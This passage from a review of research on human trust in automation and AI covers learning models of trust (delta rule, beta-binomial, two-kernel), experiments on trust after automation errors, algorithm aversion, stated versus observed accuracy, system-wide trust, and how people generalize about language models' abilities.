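Here *k* is the number of adjustable values, *n* is the number of judgements, and *L* measures how probable the judgements are under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. With 160 judgements, each extra adjustable value adds about five points to the score. The two-kernel rule has two more adjustable values than the plain delta rule, so for each participant its fit must be about ten points better for the two scores to be equal.

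The two-kernel rule had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, the start-low condition, the model that samples single memories scored best, but only because of one participant with unusual answers. The plain delta rule usually came second. It could not fit both participants' strong reactions to the latest result and the way their estimates followed the automation's long-run reliability, because a learning rate high enough to produce the strong reactions was too high to follow long-run reliability.

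The beta-binomial model did badly because it cannot represent a recency effect. Contingent sampling did even worse because the experimenters fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten, so each success left fewer for the rest of the block. In a block with seven correct out of ten, for example, the second recommendation is right 67 per cent of the time after a success and 78 per cent after a failure. Someone who learned from such sequences would have lowered their estimate after a success, but participants raised theirs. Their recency effect was therefore a slight mistake when judging the next vessel, though it would help them notice that the automation had begun to fail.

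Hutchinson and colleagues also found that people who had experienced low reliability early on gave lower estimates when the automation later became highly reliable. The slow half of the two-kernel rule also retains the influence of early results, because at a learning rate of 0.03 it takes 76 results to reduce the weight of everything earlier to a tenth.

### Differences between people

The best model varied widely between participants, which the totals do not show. For 83 per cent of participants, one model was clearly better than the rest. Among these, the two-kernel rule was best for between 17 and 48 per cent, depending on the condition. In the start-high condition, it and the change-point model were each best for 37 per cent. The beta-binomial model was best for no more than 9 per cent in any condition.

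A model with no learning, just a constant estimate plus noise, best fitted some participants' judgements. Their share ranged from 4 per cent in the large-drop condition to 47 per cent in the small-drop one. Strickland and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have tried to learn. Those in the small-drop condition may also have had little need to. The experimenters had told them that the automation had been 90 per cent reliable in the past, and it was in fact 90 per cent reliable for 120 of the 160 decisions, so anyone who kept answering 90 would have been right most of the time.

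### From reliability to trust

People can revise their trust in a system by different amounts from their estimates of its reliability. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted the beta-binomial model to predict ratings of trust on a scale from 0 to 1. They let successes and failures have different weights:

predicted trust = (*a* + *us*) / (*a* + *b* + *us* + *vf*)

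The numbers *a* and *b* set a person's trust at the start, *s* and *f* again count successes and failures, and *u* and *v* are the weights of a success and a failure. If the system's true reliability stays at *R*, predicted trust settles in the long run at

*Ru* / (*Ru* + (1 − *R*)*v*)

With equal weights for successes and failures, trust settles at the system's reliability, *R*. With a weight of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a system that is 90 per cent reliable settles at 0.78, which is a trust rating, not an estimate of reliability.

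Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used the patterns of the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, though Guo and Yang had simplified both to use only the drones' performance. The error rose to 0.085 when the model received a new rating only every 25 trials.

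For most participants, the estimated weight of a failure was larger than that of a success. This is stronger evidence of a bias against failures than the common finding that trust drops more after a failure than it rises after a success, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also reports from ratings after every trial. A learner who weighted successes and failures equally would show the same pattern. After nine successes, a tenth success raises the beta-binomial estimate by less than one percentage point, while a failure lowers it by nearly eight, because only the success was expected. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear a table, and those with higher trust seemed to lose more of it after a failure and gain less after a success. The delta rule predicts both effects with a single learning rate.

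Guo and Yang also found that the model described some people poorly. Some people's trust ratings swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust. The model assumes that a system's ability never changes, so it would adapt slowly to a drone that broke down or improved.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, took another approach to uneven reactions. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors, and reported changes in trust in steps of five percentage points. Leaving aside adjustments near the ends of the scale, the model is

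next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × recent performance + *G*

Recent performance is the latest rate of finding survivors compared with a benchmark based on the robots' longer record. The constants *A*, *B* and *G* take one set of values when that comparison is negative and another when it is not. Williams and colleagues then grouped participants with similar values of *A*. They labelled 59 per cent "ambivalent", 33 per cent "pessimistic" and 8 per cent "optimistic". In the pessimistic group, trust tended to fall quickly and recover slowly.

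### Trust and self-confidence together

Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted the automation's advice more often when they rated its reliability above their own, so a model of reliance has to track people's beliefs about both the automation's reliability and their own.

The simplest way to model drivers' confidence in their own judgement is to apply a second delta rule to their own record. Suppose a driver rates the program at 0.80 and their own judgement at 0.75, with a learning rate of 0.2 for both. If the two disagree and the driver is right, the rating of the program falls to 0.64 and the driver's self-rating rises to 0.80. After one disagreement, the driver has gone from slightly preferring the program to clearly preferring their own judgement.

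Published models are more elaborate. In 2019 Hu and co-authors combined a delta rule with terms for a person's accumulated experience and biases. Chong and co-authors found in 2022 that the same model described people's average trust in automation, and extended the approach to self-confidence. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* links trust and self-confidence. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), which cites that work, is about automated driving.

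Fitting such a model to group averages can hide how individuals learn. If ten people each lower their trust from 90 to 50 in a single step, but on different days, their average trust declines gradually. A delta rule might fit that average well even though it describes none of the ten people.

### What a good fit does not prove

Different mental processes can produce nearly the same trust after the same outcomes. If the Guo and Yang model starts from a uniform prior and gives a failure two and a half times the weight of a success, it predicts trust of 0.74 after nine successes and then a failure. The delta rule, which gives the most weight to the latest outcome, predicts 0.75. An experiment that stopped at the tenth forecast therefore could not show which process a driver was using. After five more successes, the Guo and Yang model predicts 0.81 and the delta rule 0.92.

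Even the shape of a person's estimates over time may depend more on the experiment's design than on how the mind learns. Earlier studies found that people who track a changing probability move their estimates in steps, as the change-point model predicts. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, asked 60 people to estimate the share of blue rings in a box over 2,000 draws, while the true share rose and fell smoothly. Half of them had to drag a slider to change their estimate, and for the other half the slider followed the mouse. Half of each group knew that the contents of the box might change.

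| Average number of draws between changes of estimate | Slider followed the mouse | Slider had to be dragged |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the box might change | 5 | 10 |
| Not told | 8 | 40 |

When responding took a little more effort, people's estimates became much more step-like. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may revise a private estimate after each draw but report it only when the change seems worth the effort. In the vessel experiments, the slider returned to 50 before every judgement, so repeating an old answer took about as much work as giving a new one. That may have favoured the delta rules over the change-point model. Starting the slider at 50 may also have pulled answers towards 50, although Strickland and colleagues reached much the same conclusions when they allowed for systematic distortion in how people report probabilities.

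The instructions also mattered, and for some participants their effect seemed to last through the session. An ordinary prior can't easily explain this, because 2,000 draws should outweigh it. Forsgren and colleagues think that people also hold beliefs about how the box works, and that these beliefs determine how quickly they learn. Similarly, the van driver may react strongly to a wrong forecast after hearing that a weather station has failed, but barely react to the same mistake otherwise. A fitted learning rate would capture this difference without explaining it.

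A model that closely fits one session may predict the next poorly. Williams and colleagues fitted their model to each person's first full session and predicted the second. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, shared parameter values had smaller worst-case errors than values fitted to each individual, apparently because people reacted differently the second time. The fitted values can also be hard to interpret. In the pessimistic group, the effect of recent performance was negative, meaning that better performance would lower trust if everything else were equal. This probably reflects the fitting process rather than how pessimists respond to automation.

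Predicting what people believe about automation is different from predicting what they do. Strickland and colleagues modelled judgements of reliability and left acceptance of the advice for later work. Hutchinson and colleagues report that a period of low reliability made judgements and acceptance diverge in the experiments that Strickland and colleagues drew on.

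## Experiments in which users see the results

Later studies of changing trust build on an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants spent three days running a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately to its setting.

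Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault, according to the review of the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. It then recovered. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these changes, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for aircraft cockpits:

trustₜ = 0.57 trustₜ₋₁ − 0.74 *Fₜ* + 0.30 *Fₜ₋₁* + 0.062 *Pₜ* − 0.013 *Pₜ₋₁*

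*Fₜ* is the size of the fault on trial *t*. It is 0 when the pump works, 1 when its output is off by about 15 per cent, and 4 when its output is off by about 35 per cent. *Pₜ* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible.

If performance stays at 80 per cent and there are no faults, predicted trust settles at 9.1. A single fault of the largest size lowers it to 6.2, even if the operator compensates by hand and performance does not suffer. Predicted trust recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault continues, predicted trust keeps falling for several trials and settles at about 5.0. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials.

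The equation goes back only one trial because, as Raeth and Reising explain, adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Earlier results still influence it somewhat through the previous trust rating, much as they do under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.43.

The dissertation also found that trust and self-confidence, together with individual biases, accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. So where people see results only if they look for them, they may correct mistaken distrust more easily than mistaken trust.

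The experiment had two faults in 50 trials, so it cannot show whether trust fell sharply because the pump failed or because failures were so rare. An experiment by Manzey and co-authors (2012) has the same limitation, with one or two failures among about 20 successes.

### Forty memory trials

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tested whether the pattern holds when failures are common. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. They rated their confidence, saw which picture an automated aid recommended, and chose again.

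Participants then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. Because there were only two pictures, the feedback also showed whether the aid had been right. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
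|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The table leaves out two combinations in which participants abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with, because hardly anyone did so.

Right advice raised trust by one to two points, and wrong advice lowered it by about four or five. The size of these changes did not depend significantly on the aid's reliability. Trust still ended up higher with more reliable aids because they made fewer mistakes. Final trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid.

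### Outcome bias and the user's own ability

Participants who first answered correctly and then got wrong advice from the aid lost 3.7 points of trust if they kept their answer and 5.0 if they switched to the aid's. The aid made the same kind of mistake in both cases, so the paper attributes the difference to outcome bias. A van driver who was wrongly told that a mountain pass would be open would show the same bias by forgiving the error after taking the valley road anyway, but not after getting stuck in the snow.

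However, participants chose whether to switch. They were probably more likely to switch when they trusted the aid more, and under a delta rule, higher trust falls further after a mistake. For this to explain the whole difference, trust would have to have been about 35 per cent higher on the trials in which people switched, for example 81 instead of 60. That seems a large variation for the same person within half an hour, so outcome bias probably explains at least part of the difference.

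A stricter test would follow Baron and Hershey's (1988) studies of outcome bias, in which people judged the same decision with the same odds and only the outcome varied. In a trust experiment, the experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether the participant's answer or the aid's counts.

When the advice was right, the final outcome did not significantly affect how much trust changed. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants took the advice and by 1.6 when they rejected it and got the answer wrong. The researchers suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when its advice saves them from a mistake.

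Changes in trust also depended on whether participants' first answer was right. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their first answer was wrong and by 1.2 points when it was right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when their first answer was right (by 5.0 points, compared with 4.2 when it was wrong), but that difference could be due to chance.

The paper calls this a contrast effect, a bias in which a comparison distorts a judgement. But it could also be sensible. If a participant recognises a picture at once, the question was probably easy, so a correct answer from the aid is little evidence of its ability and a wrong one makes it look poor. The experimenters set the aid's error rate, so its mistakes may have had nothing to do with difficulty, but participants could not have known that. An aid is also more useful if it is right when its user is wrong.

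### Whether people overreact to failures

Losses of trust were roughly three times as large as gains. Even an unbiased learner reacts more strongly to failures when they are rare, so the question is whether this gap is larger than rarity explains. Suppose that a driver has correctly settled on a program's reliability, *R*. For the driver's estimate to stay there on average, the gains after successes must balance the losses after failures:

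*R* × gain = (1 − *R*) × loss

Each loss must therefore be *R* / (1 − *R*) times as large as each gain. That is 2.3 times for a program that is right 70 per cent of the time, 4 times at 80 per cent, and 9 times at 90 per cent.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* made two comparisons in which only the correctness of the aid's advice differed. When participants were wrong both before and after the advice, the loss of trust after wrong advice was 2.6 times the gain after right advice (4.2 against 1.6). When participants were right both times, it was 3.1 times the gain (3.7 against 1.2). These ratios are close to what a learner whose expectations had settled would show with the least reliable aid, and smaller than such a learner would show with the other two. This is only a rough check, because it pools the three groups, trust had not necessarily settled, and a trust rating is not an estimate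 of reliability. Still, the ratios give little reason to think that participants overreacted to failures.

Rarity cannot easily explain the extra weight that failures had in Guo and Yang's model. But they too measured trust, and people may reasonably trust a system less if its failures do more harm than its successes do good. In the earlier example, wrongly trying the pass wastes 40 minutes, while correctly trying it saves 20. A driver's trust could therefore fall a long way after a wrong forecast even if the driver estimates the program's accuracy perfectly.

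A fairer test is to ask people for the probability that the system is right, then compare their revisions with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) did this for people who worked with an AI on several tasks. Their estimates moved in the right direction after successes and failures, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. The slope relating actual to ideal revisions was 0.52 across 3,430 revisions, and 0.47 in a more lenient analysis of 5,670.

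A person can react far more to failures than to successes and still underreact to both. After nine successes, for example, the beta-binomial model lowers its estimate about ten times as far for a failure as it raises it for another success. A driver who revises half as far as the model does in each case underreacts to both but keeps the same ratio. The pooled slope does not show whether people underreact equally to successes and failures, so there could still be a smaller bias against failures.

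When the average revision is half the ideal size, it can also be that everyone revises half as much as they should, or that people make the full revision half the time and otherwise keep their answer. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether feedback changes a reported belief from how much the report changes when it does. During training, someone who ignores half the results may need to pay more attention to them, while someone who revises too little each time may need to learn how informative each result is.

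The benchmark also depends on what people have reason to believe about the system. A large response to one failure may be an overreaction if the system's reliability is fixed, but reasonable if a software update or a broken sensor could change the reliability at any time.

The strongest evidence against a fixed bias comes from *Learning to Trust* (2026), in which people learned about an AI that reported how confident it was in each answer. The researchers fitted separate learning rates for right and wrong answers:

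| Learning rate for baseline trust | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The learning rate for baseline trust, meaning trust in the AI apart from the confidence it reports, was higher after mistakes when the AI was overconfident and higher after right answers when it was underconfident. A learning rate applies to the prediction error, so surprise alone does not explain these differences. Neither does a general bias against failures, which would have raised the learning rate after mistakes with both AIs.

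The researchers conclude that people learn most from the results that best reveal how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. A mistake made with high confidence is good evidence that the AI is overconfident, and a correct answer given with low confidence is good evidence that it is underconfident. The fitted rates are consistent with this explanation, though they don't show that people reasoned this way.

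### Avoiding algorithms after seeing them err

Even if people revise their estimates sensibly, they may still make poor choices about what to rely on. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants, who could earn money from either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate in every study.

In the first study, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to forecast real MBA students' percentile rank in their class. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results for those, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

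People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Those who saw both sets of results were also less likely to choose it, even though most of them had watched the model do better.

The model's advantage may have been hard to notice in 15 forecasts. Participants who saw both sets of results were off by an average of 27 percentiles, compared with 23 for the model. But in another task, where participants forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the larger of two studies with this task, even participants who had seen that the model was more accurate were still less likely to choose it than those who hadn't seen its results.

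Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. The instructions in the admissions study described it as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", so its average error of 23 percentiles may well have disappointed participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results.

Seeing a person's mistakes had less effect than seeing the model's. It significantly lowered participants' confidence in the person's forecasts only when that person was a stranger and not the participant. Participants may already have known roughly how badly they would do, and so had less to learn from their own results than from the model's or a stranger's.

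After seeing the model's results, participants were about as confident in the model as in the human forecaster, but most still bet on the human. That choice is harder to defend than their loss of confidence in the model. Self-confidence also affected the choice. When a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the bonus, people became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model hardly changed.

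Participants received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts. In the admissions study, they rated their confidence only after finishing these forecasts, so the effect of the earlier results lasted through all ten. But many had already chosen against the model by then, and they may have wanted their ratings to agree with that choice.

### The expectation of perfect automation

One proposed explanation for algorithm aversion is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines, unlike people, should almost never make mistakes. A machine's mistake would then surprise people more than a person's and reduce their trust further. In the strong version, trust in the machine falls below trust in a person who made the same mistake.

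Surprise alone does not explain that reversal. Suppose a driver expects a program to be right 98 per cent of the time and a colleague 80 per cent, and revises both estimates with a learning rate of 0.2. After one mistake each, the estimates are 78 and 64 per cent. The estimate for the program has fallen further but is still higher. It would fall below the colleague's only if the driver used a higher learning rate for the program. The driver might do so if, for example, they think the program will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions return, while the colleague will learn from it.

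People do not always expect machines to be nearly perfect, either. In experiments on loan applications, simulated X-rays and a chemical plant, people trusted advice more when they thought it came from a human expert than when they thought it came from an AI. An obvious mistake did not reduce trust in the AI more than it reduced trust in the expert. Earlier experiments had often compared machines with ordinary people, from whom participants may have expected less.

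Other studies have found limits to algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of an AI's mistake. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces the AI's recommendations.) In the experiment, people judged images and could revise their judgements after seeing an AI's recommendation. The paper examines what happened after the AI made a mistake that seemed obvious to the participant because it contradicted something they already felt nearly certain about.

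After an apparent mistake, participants revised their judgement on the next image in 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.0 per cent at other times. But these apparent mistakes mostly happened to people who seldom revised their judgements anyway. After the researchers allowed for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be chance. People still moved slightly less far towards the AI's recommendation after an apparent mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues avoided the problem of differences between participants by choosing at random who saw the model's results.

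### Stated and observed accuracy

People often hear how accurate a system is before they see it work. Developers usually measure this accuracy on held-out data, cases they set aside while building the system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes large randomized experiments that tested whether stated accuracy affects laypeople's trust in a model, and whether it still does after they have seen the model's results. The experiments measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often they changed their predictions to match the model's.

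Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy people observed. This dependence rules out the simplest account of how people combine the two. In the beta-binomial model, a driver could treat a stated accuracy of 90 per cent as a record of 18 correct forecasts out of 20 and add new results to it.

| Forecasts right, out of ten seen | Estimate if stated accuracy is 90% | Estimate if stated accuracy is 60% | Difference |
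|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 57% | 20 points |
| 10 | 93% | 73% | 20 points |

In this model, the stated figure makes the same difference whatever the driver observes, so the model cannot produce the result that Yin and colleagues found. A model in which the driver can doubt the figure could produce it. If the program were really right 90 per cent of the time, it would get five or fewer out of ten forecasts right only about one time in 600. A driver who saw this would have good reason to stop believing the figure, or to conclude that it did not apply to mountain roads, while a driver who saw ten right forecasts would have no such reason.

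He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested explanations that compared an AI's accuracy with something more familiar. Familiar analogies could make the stated accuracy easier to understand, but understanding it better did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the AI or their results with it.

### Streaks of right and wrong predictions

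People often read meaning into the order of results. Those with a hot-hand belief expect a run of successes to continue, while those who commit the gambler's fallacy expect a run to end because they think the opposite result is due. Both are wrong if each result is independent and the odds are fixed.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people read an AI's record differently from other records. They showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. Some participants learned that the sequences came from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot predicting whether stock prices would rise. Others learned that the sequences came from people making the same kind of prediction, or from dice rolls that had to beat an unknown number. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the ninth result being a success.

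Each sequence had one counterpart with the successes and failures swapped and another with the same results in reverse order. This let Herold and colleagues measure the effect of the number of successes separately from the effect of their timing. They analysed data from 810 participants after excluding the fastest and slowest.

| Change in how often people counted on a success | AI | Human | Dice |
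|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly successes, compared with mostly failures | +56 points | +61 points | +30 points |
| Successes mainly late, compared with mainly early | About 0 | About 0 | −14 points |

People responded to an AI's record much as they did to a human forecaster's. The gap between 56 and 61 points was not significant in a simple comparison, though a regression using every individual decision found a stronger response to human records. Herold and colleagues call people's view of AI "quasi-human", but the evidence that people view AI differently from human forecasters is weaker than the evidence that they view it differently from dice.

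Participants should have responded more strongly to the dice results, because the number to beat stayed the same throughout each sequence. Six successes in eight rolls therefore suggested that the number was easy to beat. A learner with a uniform prior would put the chance of another success at 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent after two successes in eight, whether the results came from dice or an AI. Participants seem to have neglected this evidence about the odds because they focused on the idea that past rolls don't affect the next one, or that a failure was due.

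For the AI, the timing of results made little difference on average, whereas participants in Hutchinson and colleagues' vessel experiments gave extra weight to the latest result. This may be because the vessel experiments revealed results one at a time, while Herold and colleagues showed all eight together, which makes it easy to count successes and ignore their order. The average effect could also be near zero because some people expected streaks to continue and others expected them to end. The regression showed a slight tendency to expect failure after the AI's late successes, which is closer to the gambler's fallacy than to a hot-hand belief.

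Participants then learned how many of their 24 decisions had been correct, and chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last sequence. Herold and colleagues had selected the ninth results so that the most common decisions were mostly correct for half the participants and mostly incorrect for the other half.

| Source of the 24 sequences | Chose the AI after mostly good scores | Chose the AI after mostly bad scores |
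|---|---|---|
| AI | 65% | 47% |
| Human | 75% | 88% |
| Dice | 79% | 84% |

People were somewhat more likely to leave a source after a bad score, and this effect did not differ significantly between AI and human sources. Most people who had seen only human forecasters or dice chose the AI, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. But the scores described the participants' own decisions, everyone had seen the same mixture of successes and failures, and nobody had lost money by relying on the AI when it was wrong.

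## How results on one task change expectations about another

A van driver who learns that a navigation program's forecast for a mountain pass was wrong must decide what else to doubt. The mistake may be a reason to doubt the program's forecasts for other passes, and perhaps its travel times, but probably not its street names. The driver can't work this out from a running success rate, which counts all results as if they came from the same task. A mental model also includes beliefs about which tasks are related, and the driver relies on these most for tasks where they have never seen a result.

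The delta rule needs one more number to represent this. When the program succeeds or fails at task A, the driver revises the estimate for task B by

change in *r*ʙ = *α* × *w* × (*x*ᴀ − *r*ᴀ)

Here *w* is how relevant the driver thinks A is to B, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (as good as a result on B itself). Suppose the driver rates both the snow forecasts and the travel times at 0.90, with a learning rate of 0.2. A wrong snow forecast lowers the estimate for snow forecasts to 0.72. If *w* is 0.5, the estimate for travel times falls to 0.81, even though the driver has not seen a wrong travel time. A person's estimate for one task can therefore change even when its outcomes are withheld, if the person still sees outcomes on another.

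*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes two strategies that users might follow when, for example, a car's adaptive cruise control fails. With component-specific trust, the user loses trust only in the cruise control, so *w* is 0 for everything else. With system-wide trust, the user also loses trust in the car's other automated subsystems.

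### Faulty gauges and drones

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system.

If one aid is always right and another is right 75 per cent of the time, their average accuracy is 87.5 per cent. A person who expects that figure from both underrates the good one and overrates the bad one by 12.5 points each. If seven of eight aids are always right and the eighth is right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 96 per cent, so averaging would barely affect trust in the seven good aids. Yet Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that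 people still judged the aids as a group in experiments with four and eight gauges. Either the loss of trust in the good aids was small, or people gave the faulty aid more weight than each of the others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* reports the eight-gauge experiment, in which false alarms spread distrust more than missed failures did.

People may judge automated aids as a group because they can't tell which one is at fault. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Walliser and co-authors tested this with four simulated drones that identified targets in images. For some participants all four drones were always right, and for others the first was right only 70 per cent of the time. Participants could check an image before accepting a drone's answer.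 Knowing which drone was faulty reduced the spread of distrust to the other three but did not end it. Participants who knew the drones' accuracy checked the faulty drone more than the others, but they still checked the others more often, and trusted them less, than informed participants whose four drones were all perfect.

Expertise may further limit how much one component's failures reduce trust in the others. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, one unreliable drone among four did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable ones. This doesn't establish that there was no effect, but it suggests that system-wide trust is not inevitable.

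Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight, and some imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks and in the plane's other devices, including the autopilot and the landing gear. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light had a similar effect on trust in devices such as the brakes.

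When one component fails, losing some trust in the others seems reasonable, although Rice and colleagues write of people who "succumb" to system-wide trust. One component's failure is evidence about another if the two could fail for the same reason, such as a shared sensor or a careless maintenance crew. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks, for example, may neglect its landing gear too. In the gauge experiments, the experimenters set each aid's reliability separately, so there was no shared cause, but participants had little way of knowing that at the start.

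### Similar tasks and harder tasks

The same problem arises with a single robot that performs several tasks, but people can't attribute its failures to separate components. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people to sort 12 household tasks by kind (picking up objects or moving around a room) and by difficulty. Each person then watched a real robot either succeed at both or fail at both of two tasks from one of the four groups. Before and after watching, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to perform three other tasks.

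After the demonstrations, participants' trust for another task of the same kind differed from their trust for the observed task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other kind. The demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks of the same kind, though they changed it somewhat for the others. The same pattern appeared with a self-driving car in virtual reality. In terms of the extended delta rule, *w* was between 0 and 1 and higher for more similar tasks.

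A single value of *w* for each pair of tasks doesn't account for which task is harder. If a robot can carry a full glass, it can presumably carry an empty plastic cup, but the reverse is less certain. Soh and colleagues found that after people saw a robot succeed at household tasks, their trust carried over more fully to tasks that seemed easier. They expected distrust to spread from easy tasks to hard ones.

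### Generalizing from a language model's answers

People can ask a language model about almost anything, so they can test only a tiny share of its uses. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the human generalization function as the belief a person forms about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

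For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on these examples, could predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would change their beliefs about other questions more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46 against 32 per cent of the time).

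These generalizations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users realize that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so every answer they get from it is right. But they wrongly assume that the second is good at all mathematics, and if they use it equally for the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

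To look for this problem in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict what people would believe about eight models, all now several generations old, and compared those beliefs with the models' answers. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally. When confidence in a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca with 0.392. That gap is small and the beliefs were only estimates, so the ranking is not strong evidence that better models mislead people more. The low scores of all eight models are more worrying. With the heavier weighting, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that people would give the model about a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering questions that it gets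 wrong.

### The assumption of human-like difficulty

People who judge a machine's abilities by human standards have often been wrong. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", the assumption that machines find the same tasks easy or hard as people do, among the fallacies that have shaped AI research since it began. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took the opposite view, that "easy things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has had a very long time to perfect human perception and movement but only a short time to develop deliberate reasoning. People therefore notice effort when they reason but not when they see or move.

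Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this assumption human projection, and in *Human Learning about AI* they tested whether ordinary users make it. They gave 414 school mathematics questions to people online and measured each question's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023 version) answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly and did about equally well at every level of difficulty.

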